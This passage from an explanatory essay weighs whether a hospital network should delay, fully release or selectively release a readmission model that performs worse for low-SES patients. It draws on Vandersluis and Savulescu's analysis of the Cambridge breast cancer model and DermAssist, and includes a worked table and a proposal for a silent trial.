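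In the EU, an address and anything linked to it are personal data. A hospital needs a legal basis for the link, must tell patients about it, and should use no more detail than it needs. These privacy rules may change too, since a broader EU proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Delay, release for all, or release for some

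The network may document its cohort fully and still have too few low-SES patients for reliable predictions. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes three options for this situation. A developer can delay the model until it works for everyone, release it for everyone because it works for most (expedited deployment), or release it only for the groups in which it works (selective deployment).

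Researchers in Cambridge built a model to predict breast cancer prognosis from the records of almost a million women and excluded men. Only about one man has the disease for every 100 women, and men differ in their hormones and in how the cancer appears. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right because the model helped women at once and did not make men worse off, and delaying it would not have helped men. Including the few male records could have given men bad predictions and perhaps worsened the predictions for women.

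Melanoma is a harder case because dark-skinned patients have suffered injustice in medicine and are already diagnosed later. In the data for Google's skin app DermAssist, 46 of 16,530 training samples and one of 4,146 validation samples came from the darkest of six skin types. The app covered 26 conditions, so many had no example from the darkest skin type. Google has said it gathered more data before the launch, and there is no public evidence of how the app performs in use, so the argument about it is hypothetical.

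If the app harmed dark-skinned patients, Vandersluis and Savulescu would rule out releasing it to everyone, since that would treat the harm as acceptable for the sake of helping others. Delaying release would lead to the deaths of light-skinned patients whom doctors could have helped. The two would therefore release it only for light-skinned patients, explain the decision openly, make human diagnosis easier to get for the excluded patients, and urgently collect the missing data. But they would release the app to everyone, and publish its accuracy for each group, if it merely raised more false alarms in dark-skinned patients and still led more of them to effective treatment.

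Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but can still be outweighed by large enough benefits to others. The objection is that the better-off group would once again benefit first. They reply that anyone who accepts this objection should also have withheld the Cambridge model from women. That reply is weaker than it looks, because men as a group have not been shut out of medical research, and data on them is lacking mostly because the disease is rare in men.

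Their own worry about incentives is more serious. A company that is allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to pay for the work of including other groups, and it can easily promise to add them later. They therefore want regulators to check that the exclusion has a scientific reason and that the company keeps to its plan. They also admit that very small groups may never be included.

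For the invented network, the choice depends on what happens to patients now. Suppose nurses currently choose whom to call by their own judgement, and that the model would lead to the same number of calls. Of the patients in the test set who returned to hospital, 100 were low-SES and 200 higher-SES. The table gives the number whom nurses would have called under each option, for two assumptions about the nurses:

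| | Delay | Release for all | Release for higher-SES only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses find 45 of the low-SES patients | 45 low-SES, 120 higher-SES | 60 low-SES, 150 higher-SES | 45 low-SES, 150 higher-SES |
| Nurses find 70 of the low-SES patients | 70 low-SES, 120 higher-SES | 60 low-SES, 150 higher-SES | 70 low-SES, 150 higher-SES |

In the first row, the model is better than the nurses for both groups, so releasing it for all patients is the best choice despite its 10-point error gap. Withholding it from low-SES patients would deny them a tool that helps them. In the second row, releasing it for all finds more patients in total, but ten low-SES patients lose a call they would otherwise have received. Selective release avoids that loss.

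Delay never beats selective release in this table, so the case for delay depends on factors the table omits. Selective release works only if care for the excluded group stays the same. If the model's list of higher-SES patients fills the nurses' day, they will have less time to identify low-SES patients on their own. The network must also know at discharge which patients are low-SES, and 5.4% of patients have no score. Software that detects unfamiliar patients might help, but Vandersluis and Savulescu cite doubts about its reliability, and they would delay a model when there is no workable way to separate the groups.

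The argument for exclusion is limited to rare conditions, in which the missing data are hard to get. But low-SES patients are a quarter of the network's population, and it could obtain more of their records within a year or two, so a long exclusion is difficult to justify. US discrimination law would make it risky to withhold a tool from Black patients, but SES is not a protected ground, so the network's own rules have to protect low-SES patients.

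The network can find out which row applies to it by running the model silently for several months. Staff would work as usual without seeing the scores, and the developers would compare the patients the nurses called with those the model would have flagged. They would need several hundred low-SES readmissions, because with 100 a difference of ten could easily be chance. They should also record whether the calls reached anyone. Cerrato and colleagues point out that a group may not benefit even when the predictions for it are accurate, and a correct flag does little for a patient whose phone is cut off. In that case, a home visit might narrow the difference in care more cheaply than retraining the model.
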